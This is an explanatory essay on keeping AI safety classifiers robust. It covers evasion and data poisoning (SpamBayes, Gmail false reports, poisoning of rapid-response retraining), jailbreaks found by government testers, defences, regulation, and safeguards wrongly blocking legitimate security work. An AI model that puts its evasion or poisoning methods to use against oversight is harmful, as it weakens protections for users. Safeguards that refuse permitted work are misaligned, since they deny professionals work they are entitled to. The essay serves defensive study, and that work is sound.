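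Honest users also change their wording. Suppose a nurse asks about overdoses, gets blocked, and asks again after explaining that she works on a hospital ward. Like an evader, she changed her input to get a different verdict, but her question was harmless and the new verdict is correct. The taxonomy covers only deliberate interference, so it has no category for her case.

| | What the person changes | When it takes effect | Result |
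|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Their own request | At once | A harmful request gets through |
| Poisoning | Data for the next version | After the next update | The classifier misjudges later requests, often other people's |
| Honest rewording | Their own request | At once | A harmless request gets through |

Evasion and honest rewording look alike in the logs because both appear as a blocked request followed by a similar one that got through. Labeling all such pairs as attacks trains the classifier to block people who clarify what they mean, while labeling them all as corrected mistakes trains it to treat attackers' disguises as harmless. In the second case, successful evasion can poison the next version even if nobody intended it to.

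Real attackers don't always need advanced methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to avoid detection. The attackers had made simple edits to the images and used none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

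### Classification as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a filter's operator and a spammer. The operator gains from correct verdicts and loses from mistakes, and loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by missing spam. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change to a message. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that reverse the verdict with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the message is worth. A spammer would not, for example, alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sold the product.

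An operator who knows this can work backwards. Let A(x) be the message that the spammer sends in place of *x*. The probability that a spam message arrives as x′ is then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The operator adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would look like x′ after the spammer disguised them. An innocent-looking message can get a high total if it looks the way disguised spam would.

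The team tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message.

| | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the changes, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

The ordinary filter missed every altered message, while the filter designed for such changes did as well as it would have without an attack. This is close to a best case, because each side knew the other's costs and the operator knew what kinds of change the spammer could make. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the other filter missed 164.

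Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds, with the spammer studying each new filter. The two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words that helped spam get through in one round became suspicious in the next, because so much spam now contained them. The spammer then stopped using them, so they looked innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Keeping examples from all earlier rounds in the training data, as Sangfor does, should make such a cycle less likely.

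### What a lower threshold costs harmless users

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a game in which honest people may adapt to the rule too. A player called Jury publishes a classifier. A player called Contestant sees it and can change an input from *x* to *y* at a cost c(x, y). Jury wants the verdict on the changed input to be right for the original one. Contestant wants to be accepted, which is worth 1, instead of rejected, which is worth −1. The gain from acceptance is therefore 2, and Contestant changes a rejected input only if there is an acceptable *y* for which

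c(x, y) < 2

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads. They call this gaming, and the term includes behaviour that is neither dishonest nor against the rules.

When the cost of a change is the difference in price between two states, Jury's best rule is a threshold raised by the amount Contestant can afford to change. If 100 books are the sign of a promising pupil and parents would buy up to 40 more to win a place, the school should require 140.

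A safety classifier blocks high scores, so its operator has to move the threshold down. If misusers can lower their scores by *b*, a request that would have scored *s* arrives with a score of s − b. To block everything that would originally have scored at least *t*, the operator needs a new threshold:

t′ = t − b

In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier caught 950 of 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose its threshold was 0.80 and misusers learn to lower their scores by 0.15, which moves 600 of the 950 below the threshold. Another 15,000 harmless conversations score between 0.65 and 0.80.

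| | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguises, threshold 0.80 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Disguises, threshold 0.80 | 350 | 5,000 | 6.5% |
| Disguises, threshold 0.65 | 950 | 20,000 | 4.5% |

The lower threshold restores the original true positive rate, but it blocks four times as many harmless conversations. Anthropic's safety margin involves the same tradeoff.

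The lower threshold is hardest on people who don't try to game the classifier. Many of the 15,000 harmless users won't know what caused the block, or won't think the answer is worth a second try, while misusers have more reason to persist. If the harmless users could lower their scores as easily as misusers can, they would all get through with only the effort of rewording their requests.

The size of *b* depends on how much a misuser loses by using a disguise. If an answer is worth *V* to a misuser, who loses *k* for each unit of reduction in the score, the misuser can reduce the score by up to V / k before the loss exceeds the value of the answer. An operator can lower this limit by training the classifier to rely on things that misusers can't change without losing what they want. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that links to malware, which is much less useful to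 the spammer without the link. An exchange classifier may have a similar advantage, because a disguise that makes the answer look harmless can also make it less useful.

Computing the best rule is practical only when costs are simple. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard for arbitrary costs, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that efficient methods can't always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless P = PLS, which is also thought unlikely. Operators of real services don't know the attackers' costs anyway, so they usually respond to gaming by retraining on recent traffic and checking the results.

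### When repeated retraining settles down

Each retrained classifier changes how people behave, which in turn changes the data for the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process comes to rest. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people respond to that model. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss, ℓ, on the data that the previous version brought about:

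θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about gives the same model again. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here the sensitivity ε is how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best values. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. So retraining converges if people react mildly enough to each change and the data clearly favour one set of parameters.

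For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, which retraining sets to the average of the latest data, and people's reactions make this average 10 + εθ. With the usual squared loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1 for θ to converge. If ε is 0.5 and θ starts at 0, the next values are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. If ε is 1.2, they are 10, 22 and 36.4, and keep growing.

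Sudden reactions can rule out a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Every prediction leads to an outcome that contradicts it, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A safety classifier could cycle in a similar way if attackers drop a phrase as soon as the classifier blocks it. The next batch of data would contain only harmless uses of the phrase. A classifier trained on that batch alone would allow the phrase again, and the attackers could go back to using it.

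The theorem is more useful for explaining such cycles than for predicting whether a particular classifier will stabilize. It requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. A linear probe can meet this requirement if it is trained with a suitable penalty on large weights, but a fine-tuned language model generally can't. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees by showing that a broad class of learning algorithms leads to stability.

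Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Attackers break this assumption when they learn or share a new technique. A classifier that was stable in March may then be wrong in June, even if nobody has changed it.

A stable classifier can still miss many attacks, because stability means only that retraining on the current data brings no improvement. The theory shows that, for a strongly convex loss, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε / γ, where *L* measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data. The two are therefore close when people react only weakly to the classifier, which is least likely for determined attackers.

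### Poisoning the training data

So far, attackers have affected the classifier only by changing their own requests. They can also plant data for it to learn from. Suppose that a system learns what is normal by averaging 1,000 data points centred on 0, and an attacker adds 50 points with a value of 10. The new average is

(1,000 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 1,050 ≈ 0.48

If the system flags anything more than 2 above the average, its limit has moved from 2 to 2.48, so a harmful item at 2.3 now gets through, even though the attacker supplied less than 5% of the data. If the system used the median instead, and the genuine points followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same 50 points would move the limit by only about 0.06.

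#### The SpamBayes experiment

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated poisoning on SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker could send mail but couldn't choose its label, so every planted message entered the training data correctly labelled as spam. The researchers wrote these messages so that the filter would learn to associate ordinary mail with spam.

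When planted messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers concluded that this error rate made the filter unusable. An attacker might want an unusable filter, because a user who turns it off sees all the spam.

The figure of 1% understates how much text the attacker had to plant, because the planted messages were very long. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the others together. The numbers also don't apply to a classifier based on a language model, because SpamBayes classifies messages by their individual words.

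A narrower version of the attack was meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker knew part of that message and planted 100 messages in a mailbox of 5,000, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. This kind of attack is harder to notice because the filter works normally for almost all other messages.

#### False reports to Gmail

Attackers have also tried to poison the classifiers in live services. Bursztein (2018) led Google's anti-abuse research team, and his overview, *Attacks against machine learning*, is based on that work. He reports that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure for their effect, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison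 classifiers, but not that they succeed.

People also use false reports against others. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down app store rankings. Bursztein advises designers to assume that someone will misuse any feedback mechanism in this way.

An AI company that learns from complaints has to consider that some may be dishonest. Misusers could report correct blocks as mistakes to get a category loosened, and activists or competitors could report harmless answers as harmful to get a subject blocked. Ignoring all complaints would prevent this, but the company would lose the honest ones, which are one of the few sources of evidence about wrongful blocks.

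*Rapid Poison*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that attackers can poison the rapid-response retraining of AI safety classifiers to make them both block harmless content and miss harmful content.

### Defences and their costs

Each of the main defences protects against a different weakness.

| Defence | Weakness it addresses | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
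| People confirm what triggers an update | Attackers can start or steer an update automatically | Slower updates; reviewers may approve examples that look correct |
| Records of where each example came from | The operator can't find and remove everything a bad source supplied | Storage and privacy; the records don't show which source is bad |
| Rejecting examples that hurt results on a trusted test set | A few examples can do a lot of damage | More computing; misses damage that the test set doesn't measure |
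| Limits on each account's influence | One person can supply much of the data | Attackers open more accounts; honest heavy users count for less |
| Bug bounties and outside testing | The operator's own staff overlook ways past the classifier | Money, and the risk of leaks |

#### Human confirmation and records of origin

Human confirmation, as in Sangfor's SESG system, should stop crude attempts, such as a flood of nearly identical complaints. It works less well when each example looks correct on its own. The messages planted in SpamBayes's training data really were spam, so a reviewer who checked only their labels would have approved every one. Reviewers also need to know who supplied a group of examples and how training on that group changes the classifier.

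Records of where the training data came from supply part of that information. Vassilev and colleagues recommend keeping them and checking that nobody has altered the data. If an operator later discovers a bad source, it can delete everything from that source and retrain from the base model. With proliferation, the records also have to link every generated variant to the attack it came from. Otherwise the operator could delete the original attack and leave hundreds of its variants in the training set.

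#### Testing what each example does

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence they called Reject On Negative Impact. They trained small filters with and without each new message, compared how the filters classified 50 test messages, and rejected the new message if it made the results much worse. The method caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed to detect the narrower attack, because that attack affected a future message that wasn't in the test set.

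Testing each example individually would be too slow for most AI classifiers. Anthropic's quick retraining took roughly 35 minutes in 2025. At that rate, testing 4,000 examples one after another would take about 97 days. Testing them in 40 groups of 100 would take about a day, but a few bad examples might go unnoticed in a large group, and rejecting a whole group would also discard the good ones.

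Bursztein recommends a check on the finished classifier that takes less work. The operator compares the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and releases the new one only if it correctly handles a chosen set of attacks and normal content. This can stop a damaged update, but it doesn't show which examples caused the damage. Both methods need test labels that match the current rules.

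Adjusting the thresholds after an attack also helped SpamBayes, but only partly. When Nelson and colleagues let the filter reset its thresholds using recent mail, it no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam. But it also labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even when planted messages were only 1% of the training set.

#### Limiting each account

In the example with the 50 planted points, a limit of five points per account would reduce a single account's effect on the average from 0.48 to 0.05. An attacker with ten accounts would still have the full effect. Bursztein warns that such limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts and route traffic through hijacked computers, and says they have helped black markets in accounts and internet addresses grow.

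A per-account limit makes an attack more expensive, by an amount that depends on the price of an account. The limit also reduces the influence of honest people with a lot to report, such as a security team whose daily work the classifier keeps interrupting. An operator could give verified organisations a higher limit, as long as it protects their accounts from hijackers.

#### Bounties and outside testers

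Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before and after release. A universal jailbreak they discovered led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. Anthropic sees bug bounties as a complement to this work because they bring in many varied reports, while expert teams can find subtler problems.

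These tests mainly look for evasion. A jailbreak bounty doesn't reward anyone for checking whether outsiders can influence the training data, so a company that wants to know would have to pay for that check separately.

None of these defences reliably stops poisoning aimed at a small group of texts. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and report that some training methods that limit each example's influence also make the classifier less accurate.

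### Secrecy and openness

Companies often keep classifiers secret to make them harder to game. Hardt and colleagues object that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions. In their model, Jury publishes its rule and still does as well as possible, because the rule already allows for how Contestant will respond. Publishing a rule does little harm if it relies on something hard to fake. An exam is still useful after its syllabus is published, but a rule that counts books is ruined once it is public. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may work well only if kept secret.

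Whether an AI company should publish its classifier's rules depends on what it would reveal. There is a strong case for publishing the prohibited categories, because honest users can then see what to avoid and can challenge a block, while someone who wants ransomware already knows that the company prohibits it. Publishing detailed exemptions is riskier, because misusers learn which purpose to claim. A company can publish an exemption for hospital laboratories fairly safely if it checks who is asking, but not if the classifier exempts anyone who mentions a laboratory.

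Scores and thresholds are more useful to attackers than to most honest users. Bursztein recommends giving as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and never returning confidence values. Anthropic found that self-assessment worked poorly for blocking in real time because attackers could see what triggered it, which supports this advice.

But a service can't hide everything, since each block is feedback. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple hidden classifiers to get past them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Keeping scores secret therefore slows attackers, which gives the operator time to notice many similar attempts from one account, but it doesn't protect a weak classifier for long. Secrecy also makes it harder for the nurse in the earlier example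 to work out why the classifier blocked her question.

Keeping the details of updates secret harms honest users less than other kinds of secrecy do. Honest users rarely need to know how many complaints will prompt a review or which conversations will become training data, but someone planning to poison the classifier does.

Anthropic gave trusted government testers unprotected versions of its models, descriptions of the safeguards, detailed rules and direct access to classifier scores, and found that this helped them discover more complex weaknesses. Scores could also help attackers find weaknesses, which is a reason not to show them to everyone. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation service need its scores to set their own thresholds, but they don't have to show them to the people whose messages they screen.

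## Combining fixed rules with classifiers that learn

Companies with adaptive classifiers also keep static tools, which apply the same criteria to every input until a person changes them. One reason is that nobody can retrain a static tool, such as a list of banned web addresses, by sending messages to a chatbot. The most common static tools are hash matching, blocklists, text patterns and published rules that staff apply.

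### How the static tools work

Hash matching finds copies of files that someone has already identified as illegal, mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software reduces each known image to a short code, called a hash, and compares the hash of every upload with the hashes of known images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, therefore recommends perceptual hashes, which still match after someone resizes or compresses the file.

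PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, shrinks an image to a coarse grey pattern and turns that pattern into 256 bits. The software then counts the bits that differ between two hashes:

d(h, h′) = number of positions i where h_i ≠ h′_i

It reports a match if *d* is at or below a limit, commonly 31. If the bits of unrelated images were like coin tosses, two images would differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8, so they would almost never match by chance. Real images have more in common than that, and false matches occur.

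Hash matching misses every image that isn't on its list of known material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. People evidently keep uploading known material, but the share of all such uploads that hash matching finds is unknown, because nobody can count the new images that the classifier missed.

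A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or web addresses that software looks for. Thorn's *Introducing the CSAM Keyword Hub* (2024) describes a free list of more than 37,000 words and phrases for AI companies and other platforms. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company and its outside search provider act against web addresses with illegal or prohibited content. Blocklists are fast and cheap to run, but they miss new slang and respellings. They also ignore context, though a survivor looking for help may use the same words as an abuser. In 1996, AOL's filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word.

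A text pattern can match many different strings. For example, a pattern for 16 digits in groups of four catches card numbers that nobody has listed, but it also matches some order numbers. Adding the standard card checksum removes nine in ten random matches. The pattern still misses card numbers written out in words, much as the model-written patterns for jailbreaks missed reworded attacks.

People who apply published rules can consider context, but they are slow and don't always agree. At three minutes each, the 5,950 flags in the earlier base-rate example would take one reviewer about 37 working days. Reviewers also see only what something else has sent them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company's experts review content only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

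### OpenAI's classifier for new images

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for images that are not on any hash list, free to organisations that OpenAI has vetted. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the classifier on user uploads and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the existing tool raised 1,000 flags and 100 were correct, the new one would raise 520 and still find about 100, increasing precision from 10% to about 19%.

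ChatGPT also now warns users who look for such material and directs them to help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. These penalties follow a fixed schedule, even though the classifier's output is a statistical estimate.

OpenAI published a model card, a document that describes how it trained and tested the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Other developers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are any better. Hash matching treats all listed images alike, although the list may cover some groups of victims better than others.

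Adaptive methods are unusually hard to use for this harm. OpenAI says US law makes it illegal to test models even with simulated abuse material, so a company can't use proliferation to turn one new image into many training examples. NCMEC instead let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software, recommends using classifiers alongside hashes because newly made material can't match any existing hash. It also warns that a classifier's precision on a test set can be very different from its precision on real traffic. Early users' results varied, though they measured different things. Reviewers at the image-generation company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags, while at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

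### The argument for replacing fixed rules

The argument for relying on adaptive classifiers alone has three premises:

1. Threats change quickly.
2. Fixed rules stay the same until someone rewrites them.
3. A safeguard that stays the same while threats change will miss more and more of them.

Fixed rules will therefore fail, the argument concludes, and companies should replace them.

Jailbreaks fit this description well. Wang and colleagues describe early guardrails that blocked prompts whose text was too improbable. These stopped only attacks that added unreadable strings, so attackers got past them by writing ordinary sentences. But some threats hardly change. An illegal photograph from 2015 is the same today, and the 12,614 reports from hash matching show that people still upload such files.

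Fixed rules can still change often. A child-protection organisation, for example, can add new hashes to its list every day without changing the matching method. The list grows only as fast as people can verify new entries, which is too slow for jailbreaks but adequate for files that circulate for years.

Even where all three premises hold, they don't justify removing the rules, because a fixed rule that misses new threats still blocks the old ones. Replacing a rule with a classifier helps only if the classifier catches everything the rule caught, and retraining can make a classifier miss threats it used to catch. A company usually loses little by keeping both, unless the rule blocks many harmless requests.

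#### What fixed rules do better

Fixed rules are predictable. A developer can check before launch whether a product will trigger a text pattern, and the result will be the same next month. Attackers can run the same check, so fixed rules are most useful when changing the text to avoid the pattern would also defeat the attacker's purpose.

A fixed rule also makes a decision easier to audit and appeal. A reviewer can compare an upload with the listed file and see whether the match was wrong. A classifier score of 0.91 gives the user much less to dispute. But hash lists are only partly open to audit, because most outsiders can't lawfully view the listed images and have to trust the organisation that verified them.

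Fixed rules also give repeatable results, but a company can reproduce a classifier's old verdicts exactly if it saves the weights, threshold and settings and runs the classifier without randomness. If the classifier changes and nobody has saved the earlier version, the company can no longer reliably reproduce that version's verdicts.

Attackers can't poison a fixed rule through the traffic they send. They may still mislead the people who maintain it, for instance with false reports, but someone has to approve each entry, and a bad entry affects only the texts or files that match it. Poisoned training data, by contrast, can change how a classifier labels texts that look nothing like the planted ones.

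#### Matching the tool to the harm

| Harm | Most suitable approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Hash matching | The same files keep circulating |
| New abuse images | Classifier and human review | No list contains them |
| Links to known scam sites | Frequently updated blocklist | The address is exact, but scammers soon move |
| Leaked card numbers | Text pattern | The format is standard |
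| Disguised requests for malware | Adaptive classifier | The wording changes quickly |
| Penetration testing | Classifier and identity checks | The text doesn't show who gave permission |
| Permanent bans | Published rules and human review | A mistake is costly, and the user needs a reason |

### A fixed floor under a learned layer

A company can combine static and adaptive tools by letting either one block a request. Let F(x) be 1 if a fixed rule forbids the input *x*, and 0 if none does. If s_v(x) is the score from version *v* of the classifier and t_v is that version's threshold, the system blocks *x* when

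F(x) = 1 or s_v(x) ≥ t_v

No update to the classifier can make the system allow something that a fixed rule forbids. An attacker who poisons the training data can therefore weaken the classifier but not the fixed rules.

The classifier also can't correct the floor's mistakes. If a blocklist includes the name of a town, residents who mention it will be blocked however good the classifier becomes. The floor should therefore contain only rules that are nearly always right, and people need a way to appeal its decisions.

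Most requests for help with weapons are too varied for a hash or a pattern to catch. The company can instead keep a set of test requests that every new version of the classifier must block. This guarantees less than a fixed rule does, because a version can pass the test and still miss the same request in different words.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the company's classifiers for approved security professionals, but even its highest level of access excludes mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. These written rules apply to everyone, though a classifier or a person still has to recognise when they are broken.

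### One update from first test to full release

A hypothetical company is running version 14 of its classifier when its staff discover a new way to disguise malware requests. They generate variants of the disguise and use them to train version 15. The company gives every change its own version number, even a new threshold or one new sentence in the policy, and logs which version produced each verdict.

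The engineers first run the new version on a fixed test set. Its results must stay within absolute limits, so small losses can't add up over many updates.

| | Version 14 | Version 15 | Version 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disguise caught | 20% | 94% | 93% | At least 90% |
| Older malware attacks caught | 91% | 92% | 91% | At least 90% |
| Weapons requests caught | 96% | 97% | 96% | At least 95% |
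| Harmless security questions blocked | 3.0% | 6.5% | 3.4% | At most 4% |

Version 15 fails because it blocks too many harmless security questions. The engineers add harmless requests written in the same disguise and train version 16, which passes.

Version 16 then runs on live traffic for a week, as Anthropic's classifier did for a month in its shadow trial. It scores 10 million conversations while version 14 still makes the decisions. Version 16 would block 2,000 conversations that version 14 allowed. Reviewers read a random 200 of them and find 30 harmful, which suggests that about 300 of the 2,000 are harmful and 1,700 are harmless. Version 16 would also allow 600 requests that version 14 blocked. Reviewers read 100 of these and find two that look harmful, which suggests that about 12 of the 600 are harmful and 588 are harmless.

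Overall, version 16 would catch about 288 more harmful conversations and block about 1,112 more harmless ones. The update is worth making if one miss is at least as bad as four false blocks, and the company thinks it is. The estimate is rough, partly because reviewers can't see how the 600 blocked requests would have turned out.

A silent trial also can't show how people react to the new verdicts, so the company releases version 16 in stages, starting with 1% of accounts. It randomly selects accounts rather than individual messages because otherwise a user could get different verdicts on the same request, and an attacker could resend a request until it reached the more lenient version. With 100,000 conversations a week, this stage adds about 11 false blocks, too few to measure reliably but enough to expose a major fault.

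When version 16 has reached 10% of accounts, it blocks a customer's automated code-review tool 400 times in one morning. The customer launched the tool after the silent trial ended. Version 14 is still loaded, so engineers can return everyone to it within minutes. Doing so lets the new disguise work again, so they also add a text pattern that matches the exact wording seen so far. The pattern will miss variants, but it gives some protection while they train version 17 with harmless code reviews. They add similar reviews to the test set, repeat the checks and release version 17 to everyone.

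For a severe jailbreak, the company could shorten the silent trial to a few hours. It would have little reason to skip the test set or delete the old version, since running the tests and storing the old version take almost no time.

### Approving the procedure in advance

If a regulator had to approve every version of a classifier that is updated weekly, an update would be awaiting approval most of the time. Congress addressed this problem for medical devices in a December 2022 law, which lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

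In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, judge its performance and release the update. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might get advance permission to retrain it for new scanners, provided accuracy stays above a stated limit. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

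Under a similar plan for safety classifiers, versions 15 to 17 would need no separate approval, because they update the classifier to recognize a new disguise for a harm it already covers. Adding a new category, such as gambling, would require approval. The regulator would then review what counts as harmful and leave routine retraining to the agreed procedure.

The comparison is limited because attackers change their wording to avoid detection, while fractures don't change their appearance. A safety classifier can therefore pass its original tests and still fail in use. The plan would have to specify how the company adds new attacks to the test set and who checks that it does.

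### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies to account for automated moderation, but not to get updates approved. Its main duties apply to different kinds of service.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish reports at least once a year on automated moderation, including indicators of accuracy and possible error rates | Online intermediaries, except small firms |
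| Give users reasons when restricting their content or account | Hosting services, which store information for users |
| Let users complain for at least six months, and not decide complaints by automated means alone | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public; small firms are largely exempt |

In its reasons, the company must say whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. It must also name the legal or contractual ground and explain why the content breaches it, so citing only a high classifier score would hardly be enough. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the wording of these requirements.

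Frequent updates complicate all three duties. A company that releases a new version every week uses about 26 versions in six months, so a user may complain about a decision made by a version that the company retired long ago. Unless the company kept that version, reviewers can't find out why it blocked the content. An annual error rate would also average the errors of about 52 versions, which could hide a month with an unusually high rate.

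It is less clear how far the Act applies to AI assistants. In its report for 2025, Anthropic covers only some aspects of Claude.ai and states that others fall outside the Act. The Act defines content moderation as action against information that users provide. Banning a user for uploading illegal images fits this definition fairly well if the assistant counts as a hosting service. The definition is a poor fit for an output classifier that stops the model's answer, because the user didn't provide that answer.

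The European Commission extended the Act's reach on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that the strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and that OpenAI must comply by January 2027.

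OpenAI will have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and pay for an independent audit every year. The designation alone doesn't entitle users to reasons or an appeal when a classifier blocks a prompt, because the Act places those duties on hosting services and online platforms. The company's own appeal process may therefore matter more than the Act to a professional whose prompt is blocked.

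### Appeals and verified access

Anthropic lets people appeal account bans. In the second half of 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 and overturned 42,000, or 10.6%. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more lenient, or that more people with good cases appealed. The 10.6% isn't the error rate for all 11.4 million bans in that period, since most banned users didn't appeal.

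An email from Anthropic (2026) to a customer describes a form that approved security professionals can use to report individual blocks they suspect are false positives. Staff review the block, and Anthropic uses the feedback to refine its safeguards, so an appeal can correct the classifier as well as help the person who appealed.

The Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Defense Access is for defensive work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for authorised penetration testing and is limited to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this level together with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

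In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton compares the programme to banks' "know your customer" checks, in which banks confirm who a customer is, learn what that customer normally does, and look more closely at risky accounts. The programme's checks can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work for a known organisation may help, which would put capable people without a public record at a disadvantage.

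techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer, is a much angrier account. Claude found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, and then the safeguards stopped his work. He objected to waiting days for approval, showing identity documents, giving up any exemption from data retention, and possibly being refused anyway. He also pointed out that criminals can use models without safeguards. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and used it to confirm the flaw and help fix it.

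Some of his objections are stronger than others. Anthropic does require identity checks and normally keeps participants' data, but organisations that already have a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Others may soon have another option. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a system for detecting misuse while the data stay in the customer's own cloud entered public testing five days after the post.

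His complaint about having to apply at all is harder to answer. Anthropic says nobody needs verification for everyday secure development, including patching known issues. If the classifier blocked that kind of work, the block was a mistake, and telling the engineer to apply means he has to spend time and hand over personal data because of it. He also wanted to test whether a public exploit works against his service, which is closer to what Defense Access is for.

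The point about criminals is strongest for tasks that an open model such as GLM 5.3 can also do. For tasks that only Claude can do, identity checks give at least some defenders access while still blocking everyone else.

Verification also gives Anthropic considerable power over who can do security work with its models. The company may refuse organisations because of the legal environment they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it may narrow or withdraw access later. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic decides those applications too.
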